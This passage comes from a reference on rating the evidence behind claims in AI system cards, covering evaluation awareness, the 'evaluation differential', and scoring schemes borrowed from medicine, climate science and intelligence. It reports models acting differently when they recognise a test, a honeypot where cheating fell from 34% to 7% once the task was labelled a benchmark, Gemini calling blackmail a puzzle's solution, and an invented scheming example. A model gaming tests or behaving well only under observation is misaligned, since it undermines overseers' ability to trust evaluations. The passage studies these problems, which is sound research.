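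The biology exercises in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, illustrate the step from capability to risk. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants working on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

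The model therefore seems to have saved people a lot of time on plans that graders didn't find very feasible. The danger depends on how much that time would matter to an attacker and whether the results carry over to viruses that infect people, and repeating the exercise with 1,600 participants wouldn't resolve either question.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version, with one correct answer per question, in its report on o3. Both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%, which suggests that o3 was no better at this kind of work.

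SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model has to identify every correct answer. Reed and colleagues point out that when SecureBio tested models this way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. They suggest that the easier format may be saturated, meaning that better models no longer get better scores on it.

The harder format can make a difference between models easier to see. As a simplified example, suppose every question had four statements to judge and a model's mistakes were independent. A model that judged 77% of statements correctly would get 0.77⁴, or 35%, of the questions right, and one that judged 81% correctly would get 0.81⁴, or 43%. A 4-point gain in accuracy on individual statements becomes an 8-point gain in the score, so the 9-point gap between o3 and o1 isn't a direct measure of how much more o3 knows.

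OpenAI did state which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report. OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain all of o3's drop from 59% to 44%.

| Possible conclusion from the 59% scores | Relevance |
|---|---|
| o3 and o1 do equally well on this version of the test | Strong, because the claim only restates the result |
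| o3 is no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments | Weak, because a harder format separates the two models |
| o3 would not help a novice make a dangerous virus | Weak, because the test involved no novices and no laboratory work |

The test's format also affects comparisons with people. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, which had been missing, to Google's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on the virology test, the experts had taken the harder format and Gemini the easier one, so the comparison overstates how well Gemini did relative to the experts.

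### When a model recognizes a test

Many safety tests measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives a user when deception would be advantageous. These tests are less useful if the model behaves differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

The more often unsafe models pass a test, the less a pass shows that a model is safe. Suppose that before the test a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that safe models pass 95% of the time. If unsafe models pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the model is safe from 50% to 90%. If unsafe models usually detect the test and pass 90% of the time, a pass raises that chance to only 51%.

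Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in its automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, and reported the results in the model's system card. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes and criticizes the card. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 meant no sign of awareness, and scores from 2 to 5 meant the signs were weak or unconnected to anything the model did. A score of 6 or higher meant the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a concrete choice.

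Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% doesn't measure how often the model misbehaved. It also doesn't measure how often the model recognized a test, because some transcripts with lower scores may also contain signs of recognition.

cheema credits Anthropic with measuring evaluation awareness and acknowledging that it affects confidence in the model's safety. The main complaint is that the card says little or nothing about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more prevalent than the company believes among its limitations, but that too is about how common awareness is.

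Without an estimate of the effect, the 43% is compatible with a wide range of misbehavior rates. Suppose an audit of 1,000 transcripts found misbehavior in 20, and awareness of being tested had influenced the model's choices in 430. If the model behaved well in all 430 only because it recognized a test, its misbehavior rate without that awareness could be as high as 45%. If awareness caused all 20 cases of misbehavior, the rate could be zero.

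There is some evidence for the second possibility. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes work by Google DeepMind researchers in which Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted a scenario as a puzzle or a capability challenge. In one case, Gemini described blackmail as the puzzle's solution in its written reasoning. By contrast, in earlier tests by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research, models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being evaluated.

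An outside experiment gives a rough idea of the effect for Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a test that tempts a model to cheat. Adding a sentence saying the environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" cut the model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the experiment tested only one added sentence in one environment. But it measured the direction and size of a change in behavior, which cheema found missing from the system card.

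### Restricting a claim to what the test supports

In May 2026, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, proposed a way to decide which claims survive this problem. They define the evaluation differential (ED) as the difference between how often a behavior occurs in test-like conditions, P_T, and how often it occurs in conditions like ordinary use, P_D:

ED = P_T − P_D

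An average score can't show this difference. One model might always show a behavior in tests and never in use, while a second shows it half the time in both. Averaged over an equal mix of the two conditions, both models score 50%, but the ED is 100 points for the first and zero for the second.

The definition doesn't require a model to be aware of anything in a philosophical sense, or even to recognize a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research by the UK AI Security Institute on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user phrased the prompt as a question.

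The proposal sorts claims into four outcomes.

| Outcome | Typical claim | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| ED-stable | "The model can do this task" | It stands for the tested conditions, but doesn't show how often the model would do the task in use |
| ED-degraded | "The model does this 5% of the time" | It becomes weaker: the result limits the plausible rate in use but doesn't give an exact figure |
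| ED-inverted | "The model does this less than 10% of the time" | The developer withdraws it for ordinary use, because the rate there is over the limit |
| ED-undetermined | Any claim for which nobody can estimate the ED | Readers treat it as weakened until someone supplies the missing evidence |

Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example of inversion. A model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that the rate in use is at most 10%. Other evidence suggests that testing suppresses scheming by about 20 percentage points, so the ED is −20. The rate in use is then 5 − (−20), or 25%, well over the claimed 10%.

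The honeypot results for Fable 5.2 fit the same pattern, if the unlabeled version, which omits the extra sentence, can stand in for ordinary use. The model cheated 7% of the time in the labeled version and 34% in the unlabeled one, so the ED is −27 points. A claim that it cheats less than 10% of the time in that environment would hold in the labeled test but not outside it. Treating the unlabeled version as ordinary use is generous, since it was also a test.

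To estimate the ED properly, an auditor writes the claim in measurable form and builds realistic versions of the test conditions. Independent raters then try to tell the original and realistic conditions apart without labels. The auditor runs the same model version in both sets of conditions and removes suspicious cues one at a time to see which change its behavior. In the final report, the auditor puts the original claim next to the restricted one and gives the reason for the change.

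So far, Vishwarupe and colleagues have applied the method only to published incidents, without running new tests. In one incident, Anthropic found internal signs that the model recognized it was being tested in about 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Vishwarupe and colleagues class the claim about programming ability as ED-undetermined, because nobody measured whether this recognition changed the model's performance. By the same reasoning, a claim about how often Mythos 5.2 misbehaves in ordinary use would be undetermined.

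The framework is less useful than its notation suggests. The formal condition for inversion, ED < P_T − τ, where τ is the claimed limit, simplifies to P_D > τ, which means the claim fails if the rate in use is over the limit. Anyone who has measured the ED by running the model in realistic conditions already has an estimate of P_D and largely doesn't need the original test score. The four outcomes are most useful when the evidence is incomplete, because a developer applying them has to say which version of a claim it can still defend.

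Realistic conditions are also hard to build. Human raters may miss cues that a model picks up, and some tests, such as competitive benchmarks, have no equivalent in ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues are most concerned about who decides what counts as realistic. A developer that decides alone could pick conditions that suit its model, so they want outsiders to be able to challenge the choice.

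### A weak argument for a true conclusion

In May 2026, METR published a review that separates the truth of a claim from the strength of the argument for it. The review examined a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

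METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because it had too few respondents, coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

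A better survey would not have fixed the whole argument. METR also objected that AI might speed up research substantially before being able to automate it completely, which could contribute to the same danger. Evidence that a model can't replace researchers doesn't show how much it speeds up their work.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. But more evidence had appeared since Opus 4.6 was released. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model couldn't do the research in question, and there were no public reports of it automating any key field. METR therefore agreed that the risk was very low.

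An evidence profile should keep these two judgments apart. The relevance rating covers the evidence the developer gave for its claim, and a separate, dated note records what other evidence suggests. METR similarly kept the original version of its review available when it published an update reflecting changes it expected Anthropic to make, and it recommended that readers refer to the original.

Later events show why the objection about speed mattered. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, METR (2026) still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. But Mowshowitz reports that by November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. These figures concern later models, so they don't undermine the conclusion about Opus 4.6.

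### A rating scale and questions for raters

| Rating | What it requires |
|---|---|
| **Strong** | Every step from the task to the conclusion has evidence behind it, or the claim goes no further than the result. |
| **Moderate** | One step depends on an assumption that is plausible but untested, and the rater can say what it is. |
| **Weak** | A step has a known fault, or several steps depend on untested assumptions. |
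| **Not assessable** | The developer doesn't describe the test or its reasoning well enough for a reader to follow the steps. |

The rater should record which step is weakest, because the remedy depends on it. These questions help to find it:

- Does the conclusion cover more people, tasks or conditions than the test did?
- Could a model get a high score without the ability, or a low score despite having it?
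- Is there room above the model's score for a better model to do better?
- Did the people or models in the comparison take the test in the same format?
- Could the model have recognized the test, and has anyone measured how that changed its behavior?
- What else would have to be true for the capability to cause harm?
- What result would have changed the developer's mind?

The last question is often the most revealing, and STREAM includes a version of it. If a developer would have called its model safe at a score of 40%, 60% or 80%, the score did not influence the decision, however carefully the developer measured it. As with a margin for equivalence, the best answer is a specific number the developer chose before running the test, so the rater should note when the number first appeared.

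## Keeping the ratings separate or combining them

An evidence profile for one claim has at least five ratings: statistical support, reproducibility, independence, traceability and relevance. A system card with 50 claims therefore has at least 250 ratings, and someone has to use them to decide whether to buy the model, allow its release or ask the developer for more evidence. The person who rates the evidence could leave the ratings separate or combine them into one grade.

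The best argument for a single overall grade is that readers will combine the ratings anyway. An official with only ten minutes will form an overall impression, probably without a consistent rule, and a colleague may form a different one. Someone who has studied the evidence and follows a published rule should combine the ratings better. When Reuel and colleagues interviewed people about evaluation results, all the policy participants said policy readers need clear takeaways because they have little time for technical details.

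The best argument against an overall grade is that it hides the specific weaknesses in the evidence, and which of them matter depends on the reader. Private test prompts are a serious problem for a researcher who wants to rerun a test, but a minor one for a company that plans to test the model on its own data. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) similarly keeps eight dimensions separate because strong performance could hide weak safety in a single score. It allows a weighted total only if the evaluators declare the weights before scoring and justify them for the intended use.

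### Averages, lowest ratings and minimum requirements

Suppose raters score each dimension from 0 (no support) to 3 (strong support). The table applies three rules to three invented claims. The minimum required scores are 2 for statistical support, 2 for relevance and 1 for reproducibility.

| Claim | Statistical support | Reproducibility | Relevance | Average | Lowest | Minimum requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
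| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | Not met |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 | Met |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.3 | 1 | Met |

Claims A and B have the same average, although the test behind claim A has no bearing on its conclusion. Averaging lets a test's size and repeatability offset its irrelevance to the claim. It also treats the ratings as measurements, when they only show order. Claim B would average higher than claim A if "moderate" counted as 2.5, but lower if "strong" counted as 4.

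Taking the lowest rating as the overall grade exposes the problem with claim A. But claim C scores 1, the same as a claim that is weak on every dimension, and its developer could raise every rating except reproducibility without changing the grade. The rule also gives more claims a low grade as raters add dimensions. If each rating independently has a 20% chance of being weak, about 49% of claims will have at least one weak rating out of three, and about 74% will have at least one out of six.

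Minimum requirements can be high for relevance and low for reproducibility, which suits safety tests that developers have good reason to keep private. But someone has to choose the thresholds, and a one-point difference in a single rating can reverse the result.

Some schemes mix these rules. *AI Exposure and AI Resilience* (2026), a framework for assessing software companies, averages five properties of the evidence for each metric into a quality score. It then limits confidence to the weaker of evidence quality and agreement between raters, so strong evidence can't compensate for raters who disagree. As with other averages, two metrics can still get the same quality score from materially different evidence, which the paper acknowledges.

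### GRADE in medicine

Medicine has the most experience with turning several ratings into one. GRADE, a system that an international working group began developing in 2000, rates the certainty of the evidence for each outcome of a treatment as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Raters then lower the level for problems in five domains:

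- **Risk of bias:** the studies had flaws in their design or conduct.
- **Inconsistency:** the studies disagree with one another.
- **Indirectness:** the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in question.
- **Imprecision:** the studies were too small to give a precise estimate.
- **Publication bias:** studies with unwelcome results may be missing.

They can also raise the level, for example when an effect is very large. Imprecision corresponds roughly to statistical support and indirectness to relevance.

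The final level does not show why it was assigned. For example, evidence from trials can fall from high to low by losing one level in each of two domains, and this can happen with any of ten pairs of domains. GRADE therefore publishes the judgments on each domain next to the level, in a table that it also calls an evidence profile. To summarize the certainty for a whole decision, GRADE normally uses the lowest level among the outcomes critical to that decision.

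Following GRADE's rules seems to help raters agree. Mustafa and colleagues (2013) asked 10 students of health research methods and 15 members of the GRADE working group to rate the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. Reliability for two raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members. Everyone used GRADE second, so some of the gain may have come from looking at the evidence again, and all the raters had done training exercises. Results were much more mixed in an earlier pilot by Atkins and colleagues (2005), in which 17 people graded 12 examples and agreement beyond chance ranged from 0 to 0.82 across the examples.

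GRADE also rates certainty separately from the strength of a recommendation, much as this procedure separates the evidence for a normative claim from the decision to release a model. An evidence grade can therefore inform a decision without determining it. Alexander and colleagues (2014) found that 160 of 289 strong recommendations from the World Health Organization (55%) rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. GRADE discourages strong recommendations based on such evidence but allows them in some situations, such as when a treatment might save patients who would otherwise die.

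### Confidence and likelihood in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rates confidence and likelihood on separate scales. Confidence, from very low to very high, depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, and each term has a numerical range. "Likely" means at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. The IPCC can rate an outcome as likely with only medium confidence. A likelihood given without a confidence rating normally implies high confidence.

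In a study covering 24 countries, Budescu and colleagues (2014) found that members of the public interpreted the IPCC's likelihood terms as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range next to the terms brought their interpretations closer to the official meanings.

Experts don't keep the scales fully separate either. Kause and colleagues (2022) asked scientists who had written IPCC reports what range of probabilities a likelihood term conveyed. The scientists gave wider ranges when the term came with "medium confidence" than when it came with "high confidence", although the official range is the same in both cases.

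Widening a range can account for unreliable data, but not for a test's low relevance. If a multiple-choice quiz is a poor measure of whether a model can break into a network, doubling the margin of error around the quiz score won't make it a better one. An evidence profile should therefore give the interval as a number and explain a low relevance rating in a sentence, such as "the test did not give the model any tools".

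### The Admiralty Code

Intelligence agencies face a problem similar to that of provenance, because an informant's reliability does not determine whether a particular report is true. The Admiralty Code, which NATO countries use in various forms, gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its information.

| Source reliability | Information credibility |
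|---|---|
| A: Completely reliable | 1: Confirmed by other sources |
| B: Usually reliable | 2: Probably true |
| C: Fairly reliable | 3: Possibly true |
| D: Not usually reliable | 4: Doubtful |
| E: Unreliable | 5: Improbable |
| F: Cannot be judged | 6: Cannot be judged |

A report can be rated A5 or E1, but such codes are rare. Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968), in research for the US Army, found that 87% of ratings used matching levels, such as A1 or B2. Some matching is expected, since reliable sources presumably supply better information, but at 87% the second rating adds little to the first.

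Mixed codes are also harder to use. Mandel and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments, with 25 and 27 professional intelligence analysts, who used each code to estimate the probability that the information was accurate. The more the letter and the number conflicted, the less the analysts agreed with one another, and the less consistent each analyst was when judging the same code again. The analysts also treated "cannot be judged" as better than "doubtful" but worse than "possibly true".

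Both findings suggest risks for evidence profiles. A rater who knows that a respected laboratory ran a test may overrate the test's relevance, so it would help if the person rating relevance didn't know who ran it. Readers may take "not assessable" to mean "average" unless the profile explains what is missing.

### AI schemes without a grade

Evaluation Cards, the database of benchmark results, is the furthest from giving a single grade. Reuel and colleagues assign no letter grades, pass marks or completeness rankings. Readers see the plain-language summary by default and can switch to the research view for more.

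| | Summary view | Research view |
|---|---|---|
| **Reproducibility** | A sentence saying that nobody documented how the model was prompted | A list of the missing settings |
| **Comparability** | A caveat in words | The size of the gap between scores, and the settings that differ |
| **Metric** | One sentence on how to read the score | The type and range of the score, and details of any AI judge |

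The summary for each benchmark also has three fixed fields: what it measures, its main caveat and who it is for. The main caveat is a good compromise for a busy reader, because it describes the weakness in words instead of converting it to a number. Choosing the main caveat still takes judgment. Early feedback was generally positive, and one policy participant called the time the cards save "huge". But Reuel and colleagues haven't yet tested systematically whether readers understand the summaries correctly or make better decisions with them.

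Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, argues that a single ladder of evidence can't work because its dimensions are independent. This book on measuring language models, dated August 2026, recommends recording six things about every main claim:

- **Provenance:** whether the result comes from the author's own program or from elsewhere.
- **Validation:** whether it comes from a single run, has been repeated, or holds for other families of models.
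- **Scope:** which models, tasks, hardware and software it covers.
- **Status:** whether it is current, limited by a known boundary, replaced or blocked.
- **Contract:** what the result is about, such as accuracy, identical text, speed or cost.
- **Canonical artifact:** the raw data behind the published number.

Verma's measurements illustrate the argument. Reusing stored computations from earlier prompts (prefix caching) changed the model's text on 51.5% of prompts (±0.9 points). It also changed a large share of the text from two other model families. This is strong evidence that caching changes the wording, but a separate study found that caching had close to zero effect on accuracy. On a single scale, the 51.5% result would rank near the top, and a reader might wrongly conclude that caching does serious harm.

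A ladder also offers no good way to rank a result repeated five times on one model against a result obtained once on each of three models. The first is better evidence that the number is stable, but the second is better evidence that the pattern is general.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) divides support for a scientific claim into several dimensions, including directness, independence and reproducibility, and matches levels of evidence to the wording they justify. At the lowest level, for example, a researcher may say only that an AI proposed a possible mechanism. Someone rating a system card could also give readers a usable conclusion by writing out the strongest version of each claim that the evidence supports. For a score of 94% on 500 unrelated prompts, that might be "refuses at least 90% of prompts of this kind".

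### AgentStripes

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, October 2026) took the opposite approach and combined everything into a single level. It gives each released version of an AI agent between 0 and 7 "stripes" for how well its developers have engineered it to be safe and reliable. The scheme covers 40 capabilities, such as limiting the length or cost of a run.

Each capability gets a rating from 0 to 3, and separately an evidence level. Documentation earns a credit of 0.5, code 0.7, the developer's own test runs 0.85, and independent testing 1. The scheme then multiplies the two:

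capability credit = (rating / 3) × evidence credit

A weighted average of these credits gives a score out of 100, and every 12.5 points earns a stripe.

Multiplying the safeguard rating by the evidence level undoes some of the separation between them. A strong safeguard that the developer has only described scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.50, nearly the same as an adequate one that the rater can see in the code, which scores 0.67 × 0.7 = 0.47. Naik and colleagues recognize this problem and report the ratings and evidence levels separately, next to the score.

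The stripe ratings also have minimum requirements, called gates. An agent can't get any stripes unless it meets four basic conditions, such as having documentation that explains its purpose. It can't get more than one stripe if any of its main safeguards is less than adequate, or more than two unless test runs have demonstrated its safety behaviors. Its final level is the one set by its score or the lowest limit that applies, whichever is lower, so a high score elsewhere can't compensate for a missing safeguard.

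Naik and colleagues tried the scheme on 30 public agents, using only code and documentation. The scores alone would have given each agent between 0 and 4 stripes. With the gates applied, 17 had one stripe, one had two, and the level of the other 12 was undetermined.

Naik and colleagues then tested how much the levels depended on the rules. Varying the weights and credits at random 2,000 times never changed the final level of more than one agent, but relaxing the safety requirement from "adequate" to "basic" changed the levels of 13 of the 30. The levels therefore depended much more on the thresholds than on the weights and credits. They had set the thresholds by their own judgment and revised some rules after seeing the first results. They also say that nobody has yet shown that agents with more stripes fail less often. Anyone who uses minimum requirements should put more effort into justifying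 the thresholds than into fine-tuning the weights.

### Confidence in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have developed methods for calculating how confident people should be in its conclusion, but different methods can give quite different answers.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies two rules to part of an argument about cyberattacks. The claim is that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its AI offline within seven days. It depends on three smaller claims, about how quickly the developer would detect the attack, revise the safety case and shut the system down. The paper assigns them illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%.

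The product rule multiplies the probabilities, which gives 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.43. The sum-of-doubts rule adds the doubts and subtracts the total from 1, which gives 1 − (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.30. Barrett and colleagues also included four assumptions about whether the steps of the argument were valid. With all seven inputs, the product rule gave 0.2 and the sum-of-doubts rule gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero.

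For 95% confidence in the conclusion, each of the seven inputs would need a probability of about 99.3%. They doubt that anyone could justify such figures, and this argument was only a fragment of a full safety case. Under both rules, every extra claim that carries any doubt also lowers the total, so a developer could raise its score by leaving steps out of the argument.

The product rule assumes that the claims are independent, but detecting attacks and shutting the system down might depend on the same staff and budget. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling evidence without considering such shared causes of failure. This applies equally to system cards, since five benchmarks that use the same faulty scoring code don't provide five independent confirmations.

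Weighing the evidence for each claim separately can be more useful. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes later work that did this for a Google DeepMind argument that a model lacked dangerous abilities. The test tasks only weakly confirmed the stronger claims, including the claim that the model lacked basic situational awareness relevant to its deployment. A developer can respond to that finding by weakening the claim or improving the tests, whereas an overall confidence of 0.2 gives much less guidance on what to change.

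Time is another consideration. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates that three more elaborate methods would take 13, 14 and 26 hours for an argument with about 350 parts. The estimates assume five minutes for each judgment about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about how to combine the judgments.

Under those assumptions, rating the evidence takes about 11 of the 13 hours the fastest method requires, and combining the ratings takes only two, so leaving them separate saves little work. A system card with 50 claims would need 250 ratings. At five minutes each, these would take about 21 hours, and many ratings would surely take longer than five minutes.

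### Weak, absent and not assessable evidence

A label such as "unsubstantiated", the lowest grade on Mahule's three-point scale, can cover several situations that call for different responses, so a profile needs a separate code for each.

| Code | When to use it | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak** | The rater has inspected the evidence, and it gives little support | A better test |
| **Absent** | There is good reason to think that no such evidence exists, for example because the developer says it ran no test | A first test |
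| **Not assessable** | Evidence exists or may exist, but the rater can't inspect it | Publication, or access for someone independent |
| **Not applicable** | The dimension makes no sense for this claim, such as statistical support for a statement that a company has adopted a policy | Nothing |

Each "not assessable" code should come with a reason, because the evidence may be secret, the developer may have left it out, or the rater may not have found it. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) proposes a similar rule for records of AI answers. When a measurement is unavailable, the system must record that fact and the reason instead of substituting a zero or a default value.

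Their scheme can also give an answer a better label because a measurement is missing. It applies a list of rules in order and skips any rule that needs an unavailable measurement. One rule labels an answer "outdated" if its freshness score is below 0.30, and the next labels an answer "stable" if several other scores are high. An answer with no freshness score can't be labeled outdated, so it may be labeled stable.

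The same thing can happen to totals. Suppose a system card makes 20 safety claims, and a reviewer sets minimum requirements for the evidence. The developer then makes the data behind its four weak claims private.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 8 | 8 |
| Weak | 4 | 0 |
| Absent | 3 | 3 |
| Not assessable | 5 | 9 |
| **Share met, leaving out "not assessable"** | 8 of 15 (53%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |
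| **Share met, counting all claims** | 8 of 20 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

If the reviewer leaves out the claims that nobody can assess, hiding evidence raises the score by 20 points. Keeping all 20 claims in the denominator prevents this. The reviewer can also give an upper figure, which is the share if all the hidden evidence turned out to be good. That figure would rise from 65% to 85% when more evidence is hidden. The lower figure should come first because hiding evidence doesn't raise it.

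A developer could still improve its percentage by dropping unsupported claims from the card. This is often reasonable, since a company shouldn't claim what it can't support. But if a claim about biological weapons disappears from the next card, the reviewer should point that out.

AgentStripes uses ranges in a similar way. If the raters couldn't assess one of an agent's capabilities, the agent's score has an upper bound that leaves the capability out and a lower bound that counts it as zero. Across the 30 agents, the upper bounds averaged 40.5 and the lower bounds 33.8. The main published score is usually the upper bound, which creates some incentive to hide weaknesses, but it is the lower bound if raters could assess less than 70% of the capabilities. For the minimum requirements, AgentStripes always leads with the lower end of the range.

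Distinguishing "absent" from "not assessable" affected 22 of the ratings that the gates depended on. The raters couldn't give these ratings because nobody had shown them the material they needed, although in every case it was in the agent's public files. Recording these 22 ratings as missing safeguards would have blamed the developers for a limitation of the assessment.

### Agreement between AI raters

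AgentStripes had three AI models rate each capability of an agent, using up to 90,000 characters of the agent's code and documentation, and took the middle rating. Naik and colleagues then repeated the process with new panels of three models.

| What the second panel saw | Agents with the same level | Agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| The same material | 27 of 30 | 0.79 |
| Mostly different selections from the same agents' files | 11 of 22 | 0.09 |

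When the panels had different material, they agreed on levels no better than chance. Yet where both panels gave a rating, they still agreed well (0.81 on a similar scale). The disagreement about levels came from ratings that one panel gave and the other left as "not assessable". The usual measure of agreement excludes those cases, but the gates don't, and one missing rating can change an agent's level. High agreement on individual ratings therefore doesn't guarantee a reliable final grade.

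Raters on one panel were fairly consistent about most capabilities, but they agreed little on whether an agent reports its failures properly (0.22) or keeps untrusted text separate from its instructions (0.37). Both questions count toward the safety gate.

All the raters belonged to one family of models, so they may make the same mistakes. No human rated the agents for comparison. The software confirmed that 99% of the raters' quotations appeared in the files, but nobody has checked how often the quotations support the ratings.

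These results matter for using AI to rate system cards. The average system card in Campsie and colleagues' collection is very roughly 200,000 characters long, more than twice what the AgentStripes raters could see. If a model reads only part of a card, its ratings may depend on which part. The rater should have the whole card and any linked reports, or be able to request them, and the profile should list what the rater saw. It is also worth rating the claims twice, with the material in a different order or selection, and reporting how many ratings change.

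### Reaching a decision from a profile

Minimum requirements are the best of the three rules for most decisions about AI systems, as long as the decision-maker sets them before seeing the ratings. The requirements should differ between decisions. The three invented claims from the start of this reference show how this works.

| Claim and decision | Requirement that matters most | Result |
|---|---|---|
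| A software company considers using the model that repaired 16 of 20 faulty programs | At least moderate statistical support | Not met: the test needs more programs |
| A regulator considers the claim that a model refuses 97.2% of harmful requests | At least one result from outside the company | Not met: an outsider needs access to the private conversations |
| A government institute considers the claim that a model is below the threshold for dangerous hacking | At least moderate relevance | Not met: the model needs a test with tools and realistic targets |

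Each result gives a decision-maker a clear answer and gives the developer something to fix. If the deciding entry is "not assessable", the result should be "undetermined", followed by a description of the missing evidence. A reader who has to act before that evidence arrives can still be cautious, but the claim won't appear to have failed a test.

The full profile should stay attached, because another reader may have different requirements. The software company might accept the refusal claim without an outside result if it plans to run its own filters. With the full profile, it could find the ratings it needs without redoing the assessment.

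## Claims that rest on systems or evidence outsiders cannot inspect

Many of the most important claims in system cards and risk reports concern things the public can't examine, such as a model that only the company's staff use. For these claims, some entries in the evidence profile will be "not assessable", but usually not all. Sometimes an independent organization has also seen the evidence and described it. Readers therefore have options besides taking the developer's word or ignoring the claim.

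### Four kinds of withheld evidence

The ratings that remain possible depend on what outsiders lack.

| What outsiders lack | Statistical support | Reproducibility | Provenance | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model used only inside the company | Ratable if the developer reports the items and runs | Weak, because nobody outside can run the model | Independence is ratable, but traceability is usually weak | Ratable, especially for claims about internal use |
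| A model open only to selected customers | Ratable on the same condition | Weak for the public, though customers may be able to rerun the test | Ratable, but customers may have business ties to the developer | Ratable, but selected customers may not resemble the public |
| A test variant with reduced safety training | Ratable on the same condition | Weak, even if the standard version is public | Ratable if the report names the variant | Often strong for dangerous abilities, weak for everyday behavior |
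| Internal data about staff use | Ratable if the developer says how many people answered and how it chose them | Weak, though an outsider could run a new survey | Usually first-party | Often weak for claims about the pace of research |

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes an internal model that the company calls Model 2. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Outsiders cannot run Model 2, but to rate the statistical support for its lead they need only the number of tasks, which Anthropic could safely publish. If the scores are shares of independent tasks, with a separate set for each model, the 8-point lead over Mythos Preview is clear of chance with about 290 tasks per model but not with 100.

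Test variants exist because refusals can hide what a model can do. Testers may relax a model's refusals before asking it about weapons, which gives a better idea of what an attacker could get by defeating its safeguards. The result is weak evidence of how often the released model would refuse, so the scope statement has to name the variant.

Data about staff use is the easiest to misread. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic employees voted with emoji in informal Slack polls in October 2026. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

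Both figures could be right. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work between one model and the next 12 times faster, and the rest, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before. The total time would then fall to 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half of what it was. The polls are much more relevant to claims about how productive employees feel than to claims about how fast models improve.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses an earlier survey of this kind and suggests that ideally a third party would survey or interview the staff and managers. This would improve the provenance of the answers, but they would still be estimates by people who may not know how much time AI saves them.

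Evaluation Cards doesn't handle unreleased models well. Under the rules that Reuel and colleagues describe, a score for a model outsiders can't use would be assessed with the same signals as any other score. The provenance signal would show that the score came from the developer alone, but the score could still pass the reproducibility check, which requires only documented settings. Anyone using the database would need to check separately whether outsiders can use the model.

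### Three tiers of disclosure

In their proposal for conference papers, Vishwarupe and colleagues make the strength of a claim depend on who can inspect the evidence.

| Tier | When it applies | What the developer provides | What the claim can do |
|---|---|---|---|
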